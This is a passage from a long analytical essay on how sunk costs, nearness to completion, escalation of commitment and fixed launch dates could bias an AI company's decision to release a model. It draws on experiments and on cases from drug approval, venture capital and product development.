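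Getting independent votes may be harder inside a company than at the FDA, whose advisers don't work for the agency. Employees have to keep working with the people they disagree with, and they may know what the chief executive wants before anyone votes. If they do, hiding their votes from one another would achieve little. It would help if the most senior person spoke last, or stayed out of the room until the others had voted.

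## Money already spent and nearness to the finish

Even well-rested reviewers who judge independently may hesitate to hold back a model that was expensive to develop. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because one has already spent money, time or effort on it. It departs from the rule that decisions should depend only on future costs and benefits.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote a US senator who argued in 1981 that ending a canal project late would waste the funds already invested. They also quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to exploit this reasoning. The executive expected that by the time opponents challenged a plant's licence, there would be so much steel and concrete in the ground that nobody would stop it. An AI company could, without anyone planning it, reach its final gate having invested so much that nobody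 would stop the release.

### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft

Arkes and Blumer tested the effect at a university theatre. They randomly assigned the first 60 season-ticket buyers to pay $15 (the full price), $13 or $8. Once people had their tickets, the price should have made no difference to how often they went. But over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who paid $13 and 3.29 for those who paid $8. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half of the season.

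This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the analysis covered only 54 people and the differences were significant only on one-tailed tests, which check for an effect in one direction. People who had paid $13 also used about as many tickets as people who had paid $8, although they had spent $5 more. Perhaps getting any discount made people take the season less seriously.

A question about an aircraft project produced a much larger difference. One group of students imagined running a company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, a competitor began selling a faster and more economical one. Of the 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the funds to finish their plane. In another group, only 10 of 60 students said they would spend $1 million to start such a project with the same competitor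 already in the market.

Past spending may also have affected how students judged the project's prospects. When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, the average was 41 percent for the unfinished project and 34 percent for the new one. If something similar happened at a release gate, the people deciding might underestimate the chance that an expensive model is unsafe and approve it without knowingly lowering their standard.

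Arkes and Blumer think people mainly want to avoid seeming wasteful. They also draw on prospect theory, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who already feels $9 million down would hardly notice losing another million, but would be very glad to win the money back.

Dislike of waste doesn't always lead people to carry on. In another question, students could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent printing press for $10,000. About 77 percent would buy it if they had recently spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, but only 53 percent if they had spent the money on a press of their own. An AI company that had just built an expensive safety filter might likewise be slow to replace it with a better one.

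### How large is the effect?

Across about 100 results from research published between 1976 and 2013, the sunk cost effect has an average size (d) of 0.50. It averages 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about continuing an unfinished project, though this difference could easily be chance. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, which covers 20 experiments, reports a large effect that was stronger for information technology projects.

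These averages could be too high because journals prefer positive results, which also inflated early estimates of ego depletion. Results also vary a lot from study to study. Diners at an all-you-can-eat pizza restaurant ate more if they had paid full price than if they had paid half. But households in Zambia that had paid more for a water purification product didn't clearly use it more. In a computer treasure hunt, most players ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when deciding whether to keep digging there.

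Knowing about sunk costs seems to help less than one would hope. Arkes and Blumer asked students whether, having already paid for both, they would take a $100 ski trip or a $50 one they expected to enjoy more. About a third chose the $100 trip whether or not they had studied economics, including in a group that had learned about sunk costs that term. This question may partly measure something else, because when both trips were free, about half of the students still chose the one worth $100. In the pooled results, familiarity with economics made no significant difference either, although very few of the samples were of experienced professionals deciding about projects.

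In decisions about unfinished projects, the sunk-cost effect was larger when a long time had passed between the first investment and the later one. With tickets and other purchases, the effect shrank over time, as people seem to gradually forget the pain of paying. A model that takes many months to develop is more like an unfinished project, so there is no reason to expect the early spending to lose its influence by the release meeting.

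### Spending and progress usually rise together

The students with the unfinished aircraft had spent most of their budget and nearly finished the plane. Either could have made them want to continue. The completion effect is a greater willingness to continue a project because it is nearly finished, whatever it has cost. How far each factor influenced the students is the most important uncertainty in applying the research to a late gate, where a company has typically spent a lot and almost finished.

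Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied money spent and project completion separately. They asked 582 business students to imagine running a company with a $10 million budget for developing a material that would hide submarines from sonar. The company had spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million, and the project was 10, 50 or 90 percent complete. Some students got only one of these facts, or neither. Each student then estimated how likely they would be to authorise the next $1 million.

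Students' average willingness to continue rose from 60 percent when the project was 10 percent complete to 72 percent when it was 90 percent complete. The amount spent had no significant effect. News about a competitor had a larger effect than either. Students were 23 points more willing to continue if the competitor's product was worse than theirs rather than better.

In this experiment, students who had spent more also had less of the budget left. Conlon and Garland separated the two in a second experiment with 226 students, where the remaining budget was either the same in every case or not mentioned. The table adds a rough estimate of the cost to finish if the project kept spending at the same rate.

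| Spent so far | Share complete | Implied cost to finish | Average chance of authorising the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $9 million | 40% |
| $9 million | 10% | $81 million | 39% |
| $1 million | 90% | $0.1 million | 59% |
| $9 million | 90% | $1 million | 58% |

Completion again accounted for most of the effect. Some of its influence was probably reasonable, because a project that is 90 percent complete should cost less to finish than one 10 percent complete. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the completion effect is a bias.

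It also doesn't show that sunk costs had no influence. Students should have been much less willing to continue a project that was 10 percent complete after $9 million of spending than one that had reached the same point after $1 million. Yet their average willingness was almost the same in both cases. They may have looked only at the percentage complete, or a reluctance to waste the $9 million may have cancelled out their doubts about the cost of finishing. Conlon and Garland acknowledge that some of these combinations were extreme, and that role-playing students probably felt little personal involvement.

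Later research found that past investment and nearness to completion both matter. Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, analysed the responses of 340 people and found that spending and completion each affected commitment, and that the effect of one depended on the level of the other. Billings and Thorsteinson (2023), in *Sunk Cost and Completion Effects in Progress Decisions Involving Time*, used ten scenarios in which people had invested time. They also found both effects, and completion was the stronger predictor.

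People may not know whether money already spent or nearness to the finish is influencing them. Business students asked about an unfinished IT project were more willing to continue when the company had spent more and when the project was closer to completion, but they were more likely to give the spending as their reason than the closeness to completion. If a release committee behaved the same way, keeping the budget out of its papers would address only part of the problem, because everyone would still know that the model was almost ready.

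Those students were also less inclined to persist if they could use the money for something else. An AI company often has another model on the way, and if it will arrive soon, the company loses less than it seems by holding back the current one. A committee could ask what the company would do with the staff and computing power in the meantime.

### Two models with the same test results

Suppose a company has two models, Heron and Wren, and estimates from the evidence that each has a 4.5 percent chance of being unsafe. Each would bring $400 million in benefits if it is safe and do $8 billion of harm if it isn't. Each also needs another $5 million of work before launch. The company has already spent $5 million on Heron and $95 million on Wren, so measured by spending, Heron is 50 percent complete and Wren is 95 percent complete.

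Under the earlier formula, the release threshold for both models is (400 − 5)/(400 + 8,000), or 4.7 percent. Each model's chance of being unsafe is below that, so the company should release both. If the chance were 5 percent for each, it should hold both. In either case, a committee would be wrong to release only Wren, even if it felt natural to finish the model that was nearly done.

Now suppose that each model will cost $100 million in total, so Heron needs another $50 million and Wren still needs $5 million. Heron's threshold falls to 4.2 percent, while Wren's stays at 4.7. If each has a 4.5 percent chance of being unsafe, the company should release Wren and hold Heron, because Wren has $45 million less left to pay. Wren has also already cost $45 million more, which is not a reason to treat it differently, but the two are easy to confuse because the sums are the same.

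A lower remaining cost is a good reason to consider nearness to completion, but it makes only a small difference. Cutting that cost from $50 million to $5 million raises the threshold by about half a percentage point, because the possible harm is so much greater than the cost of finishing. At a real final gate, most models have little left to pay for, so nearness to completion should rarely determine whether a model is released.

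### What changes near the end

In a laboratory study (*Decision-making and behavior fluidity*, 2004), participants rated finishing a project as more important as the end approached, and economic aims such as staying within budget as less important. He and Mittal (2007), in *The Effect Of Decision Risk And Project Stage On Escalation Of Commitment*, found that a decision's risk influenced people most when they were about halfway through, and that the need to complete the project had more effect near the end. If the same is true of safety risks, bad test results might change fewer minds at the final gate than they would have earlier.

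But safety doesn't seem to suffer most at the end. In *Decision-making and behavior fluidity*, people devoted the least to safety in the middle of projects, and accidents among road construction workers peaked near the midpoint. Building a road is very different from developing a model, and these workers were protecting themselves as well as others. Still, the result is a reason to also look at the middle of a model's development, when staff may already be using the model internally but the launch review is still some time away.

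Nearness to completion may also affect what the release committee sees. *The Consequences of Completion* (2011) reports three studies that linked high completion to a tendency to conceal negative information about a project. Even an impartial committee could then approve a model because someone had left out a worrying result. Giving the committee direct access to the full test records would help more here than reminding it to ignore sunk costs.

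Companies can try to guard against this by setting a stopping rule in advance, but a near miss can tempt people to carry on. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave MBA students a struggling product with a market share of 23.75 percent. Some had a rule requiring a share of at least 25 percent, and 72.6 percent of them chose to continue the product, compared with 50.8 percent of those without a rule. Even students who had not launched the product themselves were more likely to continue it if they had the rule (69 percent, compared with 35 percent without it).

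The rule seems to have made the product look close to acceptable. Students given the rule rated its performance as less bad and its goals as more attainable than students who had only the company's original forecasts. In a second version, where the minimum share was 10 percent and the actual share was 9.5 percent, the difference was smaller and not clearly significant overall.

Thresholds could still help AI companies, because the students in the study were free to ignore the rule, and many did. A company could decide beforehand what happens after a narrow failure, such as an automatic delay until the developers fix the problem and run new tests. The committee would then have much less room to treat 9.5 as close enough to 10.

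### When honouring sunk costs makes sense

McAfee and colleagues argue that responding to sunk costs can be reasonable because of reputation or the information that past spending carries. It may also help with discipline.

Partners may stop trusting a company that keeps abandoning projects, and good engineers may stop joining it. When deciding whether to hold a model back, the company should consider these future losses, but also the damage to its reputation if the model hurts someone.

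Reputation can also matter more to the manager than to the company. Harrison and Harrell (1993), in *Impact of Adverse Selection on Managers Project Evaluation Decisions*, found experimental support for the claim that a manager with private information and an incentive to shirk can act rationally by continuing a failing project, even though this looks irrational from the firm's perspective. This helps explain why sensible people persist with bad projects, but it doesn't make their decisions good for the company or for anyone outside it. The remedy would be to change the manager's incentives or share the information, because teaching managers about sunk costs would do neither.

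The argument from discipline is that people often give up too easily, and thinking about money already spent can keep them going. Someone who has paid for a year at the gym may go on a cold evening to avoid wasting the fee. This can be wise if the main temptation is to quit. Near a launch, a company is more likely to be tempted to go ahead, and the commitment worth honouring is the safety standard it set when it was calmer.

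Past choices can also carry information. If careful people approved $95 million for Wren, they may have had good reasons that nobody now remembers. Time already spent can be informative too. Arkes and Blumer accept that it can be rational for someone who has waited a long time for a bus to keep waiting, because the bus is more likely to arrive soon.

But the people who approved Wren's budget were mostly judging whether it would be useful and profitable. They couldn't have known the results of safety tests that nobody had run yet. Their approval might be good evidence about the benefits of release, but it is very weak evidence about whether the finished model is dangerous. If the committee's estimates already include the reasons for that approval, treating the spending as another point in the model's favour would count those reasons twice.

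### Wasted money and harm to other people

Nearly all of these experiments are about wasting money, usually a company's own. People might care less about waste when someone else could get hurt, as at a release gate.

Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019), in *Wronging past rights*, found no such protection. They asked people to imagine developing a drug that required killing laboratory monkeys, when a competitor was already selling a better drug. Some were told they had already tested the drug on 900 monkeys and needed 100 more to finish, while others were told they hadn't started and needed 100 in total. The first group was more willing to go ahead (effect size d = 0.68). The effect was smaller when the experiments used pine trees instead of monkeys (d = 0.26).

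In a second scenario, about bulldozing land for a road the city no longer needed, the sunk-cost effect was 0.83 when the plots held people's homes and 0.36 when they were empty government land. Sunk costs also made people rate the harmful actions as more morally acceptable, though these effects were smaller, at 0.36 for the monkeys and 0.31 for the homes.

The researchers preregistered the experiments, which makes selective reporting less likely. But they excluded 832 people for failing comprehension questions, leaving 1,592. They are also cautious about whether the effect is stronger when others get hurt. The difference was statistically clear only in the road scenario, and monkeys and houses may have seemed a bigger investment than trees and weeds. As with the aircraft, the people who had invested more were also 90 percent of the way through, so the completion effect could explain some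 or all of the results.

The harm in these scenarios was certain and the benefit was close to nothing. A model at the final gate usually has large expected benefits and a small chance of serious harm. A committee could easily persuade itself that such a chance was acceptable, but it would also much more often have a good case for going ahead.

Holding a model back also needn't waste what the company has spent. The students in the aircraft study could only finish the plane or lose everything, whereas an AI company can delay a launch, limit who gets access, or use what it has learned in the next model. Sunk costs will therefore probably bias a committee most strongly against refusing release permanently. A committee that can choose only between full release and cancellation may find it harder to act on bad test results than one that already knows what a three-month delay or a restricted release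 would involve.

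## Escalation of commitment by those who started the project

The people who decide whether to release a model may have backed it from the beginning, for example by arguing for its budget, choosing its design or promising it to customers. Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. It overlaps with the sunk-cost effect, but much of the research is specifically about whether people persist more with a failing project when they chose it themselves. If they do, a company could improve its final gate by giving the decision to somebody else, but if people persist for other reasons, a newcomer might make the same mistake.

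### Staw's experiment

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked people to imagine running the finances of a company whose income was falling. The company had $10 million to spend on developing either its consumer products or its industrial ones. Some participants made this choice, while others learned that somebody else had made it. Everyone then saw five years of results. Half learned that the chosen products had done badly while the other products had recovered, and half learned the opposite. Finally, all participants divided another $20 million between the two product lines.

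People who had picked the failing products themselves gave them about $13 million of the new money, compared with about $9 million from people who had inherited the failure. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification. People who invest more can keep hoping that their original choice will turn out to be right, whereas moving the money elsewhere means admitting a mistake.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used Staw's scenario with 365 Polish speakers, about one and a half times the original sample. Participants gave more to whichever products were doing well, and who had made the first choice made no detectable difference. Białek and colleagues also describe earlier attempts, which had mixed results. One found the effect in simulated management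 decisions, another found none in marketing, and a third found it among German participants but not Chinese ones.

More recent support is partial. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reproduced some but not all of Staw's findings. In an economics experiment, Martens and Orzen (2021, *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*) found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the original investment and it had lost money.

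Responsibility therefore probably matters in some circumstances, but Staw's result isn't a reliable guide to how much. It may be important that Staw asked the people who made the first choice to justify it in writing, while Białek and colleagues did not. If writing a defence is what commits people, the effect could be stronger at an AI company where a model's champions also write the case for launching it.

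### Pride, beliefs and careers

People might also persist because they still believe in the project. Staw's experiment can't rule this out, because people who chose consumer products presumably thought they were the better investment, while people who inherited the choice may never have agreed with it. The two groups could then differ in what they believe as well as in whether they have a decision of their own to defend.

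In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) tried to separate these explanations. They gave 142 MBA students and managers a case about a company considering a $2.5 million investment in an improved valve for trucks. Highly involved participants decided whether to launch it, and were told that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management. The others only gave their boss an anonymous opinion of its prospects and then, in the story, spent two years on a different project.

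All participants then learned that the valve had won much less of the market than expected because of a production problem that nobody could fix. The market had grown faster than forecast, but the company could still expect substantially more from selling the equipment than from continuing, and participants saw both figures. In an earlier study with a similar case, all 20 academic experts who saw the financial information chose to stop. In this one, after the researchers excluded 12 people who had opposed the launch or seemed likely to have done so, 68 of the remaining 130 chose to continue.

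Highly involved participants were more likely to continue, but the effect of involvement was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12) once the researchers controlled for participants' current beliefs about the valve. Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that biased beliefs drive escalation and that involvement isn't necessary for it.

People can escalate without having made the first decision, but the study doesn't show that involvement is unimportant. Involvement multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3 before adjusting for beliefs and by about 2.2 afterwards. The adjustment mainly made the estimate less precise, and the results are consistent with anything from slightly lower odds to odds six times as high.

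The evidence that beliefs matter is stronger. People who had been more optimistic at the start interpreted the same bad news more favourably, and the difference was larger than their earlier information could justify. Participants also tended to give less weight to factors with disappointing results and more weight to those with encouraging ones. The original analysis had attributed 70 percent of the valve's financial success to market share and 8 percent to market growth, and nothing in the new information changed that.

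A release committee could do the same with safety tests. Suppose the evidence so far implies a 2 percent chance that a model is unsafe. The model then fails a test that unsafe models fail six times as often as safe ones. The chance should rise to 10.9 percent, above the 4.8 percent threshold in the earlier example. A member who decides that the test is unrealistic, and that unsafe models fail it only twice as often, will put the chance at 3.9 percent and vote for release. The member could be right about the test, but that judgement would be easier to trust if the committee had written down how much the test mattered before anyone saw the result.

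Managers also have a career motive to escalate. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers as more competent, warm and confident if they escalated after an earlier investment. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. A manager who expects this reaction could persist with a project they know is bad. Biyalogorsky and colleagues describe a former chief executive of Kodak who tried to change this incentive by counting a product team as successful if it was right to stop.

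These explanations have different implications for a release gate:

| Reason for persisting | Would a new decider share it? | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying one's own choice | Not unless they also backed the project | Someone else makes the decision |
| Biased beliefs | Yes, if they already expected success | Agreeing beforehand how much each test counts |
| Career incentives | Yes, if a launch would help their career | Rewarding people for well-founded holds |

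In a 2012 meta-analysis of the causes of escalation, based on more than 160 studies, Sleesman and colleagues found strong evidence that people persist more after spending more money and time. Liang cites their review among the evidence that people responsible for a project are more likely to continue it. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) cites it on the influence of anticipated regret. Escalation is therefore unlikely to have a single cause. But pooling the studies can't fully separate pride from belief, because most of them did not control for people's initial beliefs, according to a critic quoted by Biyalogorsky and colleagues.

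### Bad news at successive gates

In most of these experiments, participants make one decision after the bad news, whereas an AI model passes through several reviews. Schmidt and Calantone (1998), in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, asked managers to make a go/no-go decision at each stage of an imaginary project. Some were developing an innovative product, and others a slightly smaller and cheaper version of an existing one. Both groups saw the same forecasts, which fell further below the company's targets at each stage.

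Managers with the innovative product were more optimistic about it, more committed to it, and more likely to continue developing it and take it to market. This is worrying for AI because the most innovative models may also have the most dangerous new abilities. If people are keenest on those models, they will be most biased where a mistaken release could do the most harm.

Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, reports a three-stage experiment with 285 business people. Those who were personally responsible for starting the project were generally more committed to it, and this difference did not shrink as the project went on, although commitment generally fell from stage to stage. The credibility of the forecasts' source made no difference.

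The fall in commitment counts against the idea that people become more attached to a project the longer it lasts. But it doesn't show that participants judged best at the end, because the forecasts were also worst at the last stage, so even a slow learner should have been most willing to stop then. To isolate the effect of lateness, an experiment would have to give people the same bad news at different stages. It would also need to last longer, because participants in a classroom exercise haven't spent a year working on the product.

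### How projects escalated at Sony Ericsson

Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied projects at the former mobile phone maker Sony Ericsson. They found that commitment to projects could escalate through the company's stage-gate process, even though the process was meant to limit early commitment.

The difficulty began with the business case, the argument that a project would be worth its cost. Early on, so much was uncertain that a business case was hard to disprove. If a team forecasts that a phone will sell five million units in two years' time, a sceptic can doubt the number but has little evidence against it. A gate at this point may therefore stop very few projects, even if everyone takes it seriously.

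Managers could have checked the forecasts against better information that became available later, but by then they were increasingly focused on completing the project, which discouraged them from updating the business case. A manager could pass an early gate because nobody yet knew enough to object, then pass a late one without anyone going back to the original argument.

People did sometimes revise a business case downwards, but *Stage-Gate Escalation* reports that the extra attention from the organisation seemed to make cancellation less likely rather than more. Perhaps senior managers who noticed a struggling project tried to rescue it. Or people may have revised the case only for important projects, which the company would have been reluctant to cancel anyway. Attention would be harmful in itself only under the first explanation.

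Klingebiel and Esser found the same patterns in data from a second company, so they weren't peculiar to Sony Ericsson. But both companies were trying to make money from new products, and finishing a product that is nearly done can make sense because the remaining cost is low. The study is therefore stronger evidence that managers didn't reconsider their assumptions than that each late approval was a mistake.

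The parallel with AI safety is only partial. An AI company deliberately collects new evidence about danger late in development, so the committee can't easily avoid looking at it. The case for the model's benefits is much more like a phone's business case, because someone may have estimated those benefits a year earlier, before competitors released similar models.

An outdated estimate can lead to the wrong decision. In the earlier example, the harm from a false release was twenty times the benefit of releasing a safe model, which gave a threshold of 4.8 percent. If competing models have halved that benefit, the threshold falls to 2.4 percent. The company should now hold back a model with a 3 percent chance of being unsafe, but a committee using the old estimate would release it. The company could avoid this by requiring a new estimate of the benefits at the final gate, preferably from someone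 who didn't write the original one.

### Venture capital, bank loans and drug trials

Venture capital firms also invest in stages, giving a young company enough money to reach its next goal and then deciding whether to fund another round. Guler (2007) found that firms became less likely to drop a company as they took part in more rounds, even though the expected returns declined. The declining returns suggest that the investors persisted too long. The falling rate of termination would not be enough to show this, because the weakest companies should fail early.

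Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks set aside more money for bad loans, and wrote more of them off, after senior managers left. This fits the idea that managers are slow to admit that their own loans have failed. But new managers also have a selfish reason to write off loans early, since they can blame their predecessors for the losses and take credit for the recovery. They may therefore have judged the loans too harshly.

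Drug development is the closest parallel to a safety decision, because a company may learn very late that its product is dangerous. Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, put the direct cost of trials at about $25 million for phase I, $59 million for phase II and $255 million for phase III. In their data, nearly half of the drugs that reached phase III failed there, when the most expensive trials were already under way.

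In December 2006, Pfizer discovered during phase III that its heart drug torcetrapib increased the risk of death and heart problems. The company quickly stopped development, even though it had invested $800 million and expected sales of around $20 billion a year. A company can therefore abandon an expensive and promising product close to the end of development, but the evidence in this case was unusually clear. Deaths in a clinical trial are harder to explain away than an ambiguous score on a test of dangerous abilities.

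Other companies responded differently to the same news. AstraZeneca ended work on a similar drug, while Merck slowed its own project and studied the underlying biology. Months later, Merck's drug showed no sign of raising blood pressure. Bad news about one product doesn't always justify cancelling every similar one, and delay can sometimes be better than stopping or carrying on.

These figures don't show how many of the failures should have come sooner. Garzón-Vico and colleagues note that employees may withhold information about a failure because they fear punishment, which would make it harder for managers to recognise similar trouble elsewhere. They also found that firms' later projects benefited from experience of late failures but not of early ones. They think firms give too little attention to inexpensive failures. An AI company could make the same mistake if it carefully investigated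 public incidents but not the dangerous behaviour that its testers caught in time.

### Does a new decider help?

The most obvious remedy is to let someone who didn't start the project decide whether to finish it. Liang's experiment with MBA students and a struggling product tested this together with a stopping rule. The published results imply these rates of continuing:

| Decision-maker | No stopping rule | Stopping rule narrowly missed |
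|---|---|---|
| Launched the product | 67% | 77% |
| New to the product | 35% | 69% |

Without a rule, a new decider was about half as likely to continue as the person who had started the project. With only about 30 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 55 percentage points. When there was a rule and the product had almost met it, most of the difference disappeared.

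Evidence from working organisations is also moderately encouraging. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) found "conditional support" in a real organisation for separating the initial decision from later ones. Biyalogorsky and colleagues describe McNamara, Moon and Bromiley's study of commercial lending, in which changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but didn't eliminate it. A 2022 experiment by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on changing who is responsible had mixed results.

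If biased beliefs are the main problem, the new decider should have had no part in approving the project and should have no strong expectations about it. This may be hard to arrange at an AI company, where most senior people will have heard about a new model for months and many will have used it. In an experiment with 200 managers, Yang, Chen and Zhang (2017), in *The cognitive antecedents of go/stop decisions*, found that people were more inclined to continue a failing project when they saw the business environment as an opportunity, and also when they saw certain kinds of threat in it. Someone from another team could easily see the same opportunity and threats, since they may share the company's view of its competitors.

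A complete outsider would avoid some of this but might know too little. In the earlier example, three independent passes reduced the chance that a model was unsafe from 20 percent to 1.8 percent. Someone who ignored those passes to keep an open mind would hold back a model that the company should release. The new decision-maker therefore needs the full test record, including the reasons for earlier approvals, but doesn't need to know how enthusiastic colleagues are about the launch.

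The company should also let the new decider set the schedule. Nickel and colleagues describe two experiments from 2024, with 208 people in total. Escalation was highest when people had set the project's goal themselves, lower when somebody had assigned it and lowest when they had inherited it. Inheriting a goal reduced escalation but didn't necessarily eliminate it. If the outgoing team has already announced a date, the new decider may feel responsible for meeting it.

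### Stopping rules, visual aids and outside advice

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested stopping rules that managers adopted when they launched a product. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, the rules reduced escalation, but some managers ignored the rule they had set.

Someone other than the project's leader should therefore have the power to enforce the rule. An AI company might let the head of product help write the standard for a dangerous ability but require a separate safety official to approve any exception. The official would have to give written reasons, which would at least make it obvious when the company had changed its standard after seeing the results.

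Behrens and Ernst (2014), in *What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action?*, tested two other remedies, visual decision aids and advice from a consultant. They asked 137 research and development managers whether to continue a project in a stage-gate system as its losses grew. Each remedy made the managers less likely to continue, and the two together had the strongest effect. The combination worked better before a product went on sale than afterwards, which is a reason to use it at the release gate rather than after a model is in public use.

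Who gives the advice may matter. Nickel and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which recommendations from an entrepreneur's own team increased persistence with losing projects, and a simulation with 66 teams in which shared hope increased escalation more than shared fear reduced it. So asking more people from the project may just add enthusiasm. An outside adviser is more likely to help, provided they aren't seeking another contract from the person who wants to launch.

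Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggest asking decision-makers to write down how they might be wrong. This takes little effort and seems sensible, but they warn that careful reasoning may not undo a belief that people didn't reach that way. A member who loves using a new model, for example, might write a good list of its dangers and still be sure it is safe.

### Stopping a good project too soon

The laboratory tests of these remedies by Behrens and Ernst, Liang, and Biyalogorsky and colleagues all used projects that were doing badly, so any change that made people stop more often looked like an improvement, even one that would make managers cancel everything. To find out whether a new decider has better judgement or is just harsher, researchers would also have to include projects that deserve to continue.

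Stage-gate systems may already lead companies to discard some projects that could have succeeded. *Get fat fast* examines this possibility for projects whose workload people usually underestimate at the start. Such a project will seem to be going wrong as the true amount of work emerges, even if it is still worth finishing. An AI model could be in a similar position if its safeguards take longer to build than planned. The delay would be a reason to revise the schedule, but it wouldn't by itself make the finished model more dangerous.

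Mistakes of this kind are as hard to detect as false holds. Nickel and colleagues note that companies often recognise them only when a competitor succeeds or the market changes. They ran two experiments, with 302 participants in total, to see how innovation managers' past mistakes affected their decisions about a new project that was failing. Some managers had previously continued a bad project, and others had abandoned a good one.

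Having continued a bad project made managers expect to regret doing so again, which reduced escalation among those less concerned with duties and avoiding losses. Having abandoned a good project made managers expect to regret stopping, which increased escalation among those strongly oriented towards ideals and gains. In an older pair of experiments with 121 people, described by Nickel and colleagues, regret over one escalation also reduced escalation in the next task.

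One outcome is weak evidence about where the release threshold should be. If a competitor had released a similar model without visible harm after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's staff could have concluded that they had been too cautious and become more lenient with the next model, even if the evidence had justified the hold.

A harmful release could have the opposite effect and make a company refuse models it should approve. In either case, before changing its standard, the company should review what the committee knew when it decided.

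## Launch dates and the time left for the last check

A decision-maker who is alert, careful and not attached to a model can still approve it too early if there is no time left to test it properly. This can happen when the company fixes the launch date early, the first stages of work overrun, and the final review has to fit into the remaining time.

### How the final review loses its time

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in ten weeks and to run the three independent checks from the earlier example. The first check comes after training. The final review contains the other two, which take one week and two weeks. Training and the first check then each take a week longer than planned.

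| Stage | Plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Finish training | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 1–4 |
| First check | Weeks 4–5 | Weeks 5–7 |
| Build safeguards | Weeks 6–7 | Weeks 8–9 |
| Final review (second and third checks) | Weeks 8–10 | Week 10 |
| Launch | End of week 10 | End of week 10 |

The work is two weeks behind on a ten-week plan, but the final review has lost two-thirds of its time. Every other stage can pass its delay on to the next one, but extending the final review would delay the launch. The review can't easily start early, because the testers need the finished model and its safeguards.

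Only the one-week check fits before the launch date. A model that passes it has passed two checks and has a 4.2 percent chance of being unsafe, compared with 1.8 percent after three passes. Both are below the release threshold of 4.8 percent, but the third check is still worth running if the combined loss from testing and delay is less than 0.46B, where B is the benefit of releasing a safe model.

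Before the company announces a launch date, a two-week delay might cost 0.2B, and a sensible decision-maker would wait for the third check. Once the company has booked an event and promised the model to customers, the same delay might cost 0.6B, and the sensible choice is to release the model after it passes two checks. If the company treated 1,000 such models this way, it would release 32 unsafe ones instead of 13.

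Nobody in this example is biased. The consequences of missing the date are still to come, so unlike sunk costs, they belong in the calculation. A company may, however, count its own embarrassment more fully than harm to strangers. If anyone made a mistake, it was whoever announced the date before the tests were done, so an investigator who looked only at the final decision would find nothing wrong with it.

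### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The best evidence on deadlines and safety comes from the FDA. In 1992, Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. The FDA now aims to decide 90 percent of applications by a deadline, which since 1997 has been ten months for most new drugs and six for priority ones. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, so patients got new drugs sooner.

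The deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analysed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Standard drugs originally had a twelve-month deadline, and their approvals surged in the twelfth month. When the deadline moved to ten months, the surge moved to the tenth, and it's hard to see what besides the deadline could have caused that shift.

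Whether the rush made drugs less safe is more controversial. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in March 2008 that 14 percent of drugs approved near the deadline later had a serious safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a new boxed warning, compared with 3 percent of others. The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter admitted to missing a few boxed warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed others. That July, KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gave the revised figures as 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others.

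That is still a threefold difference, but it rests on only about 24 drugs with problems, so a few corrections can change it a lot. The 2012 study had the same difficulty. Among 337 drugs approved after the deadlines were introduced, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The published standard errors give plausible ranges of 1.2 to 8.7 for the first figure and 1.5 to 32 for the second.

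In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting for these, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the corrections wrong.

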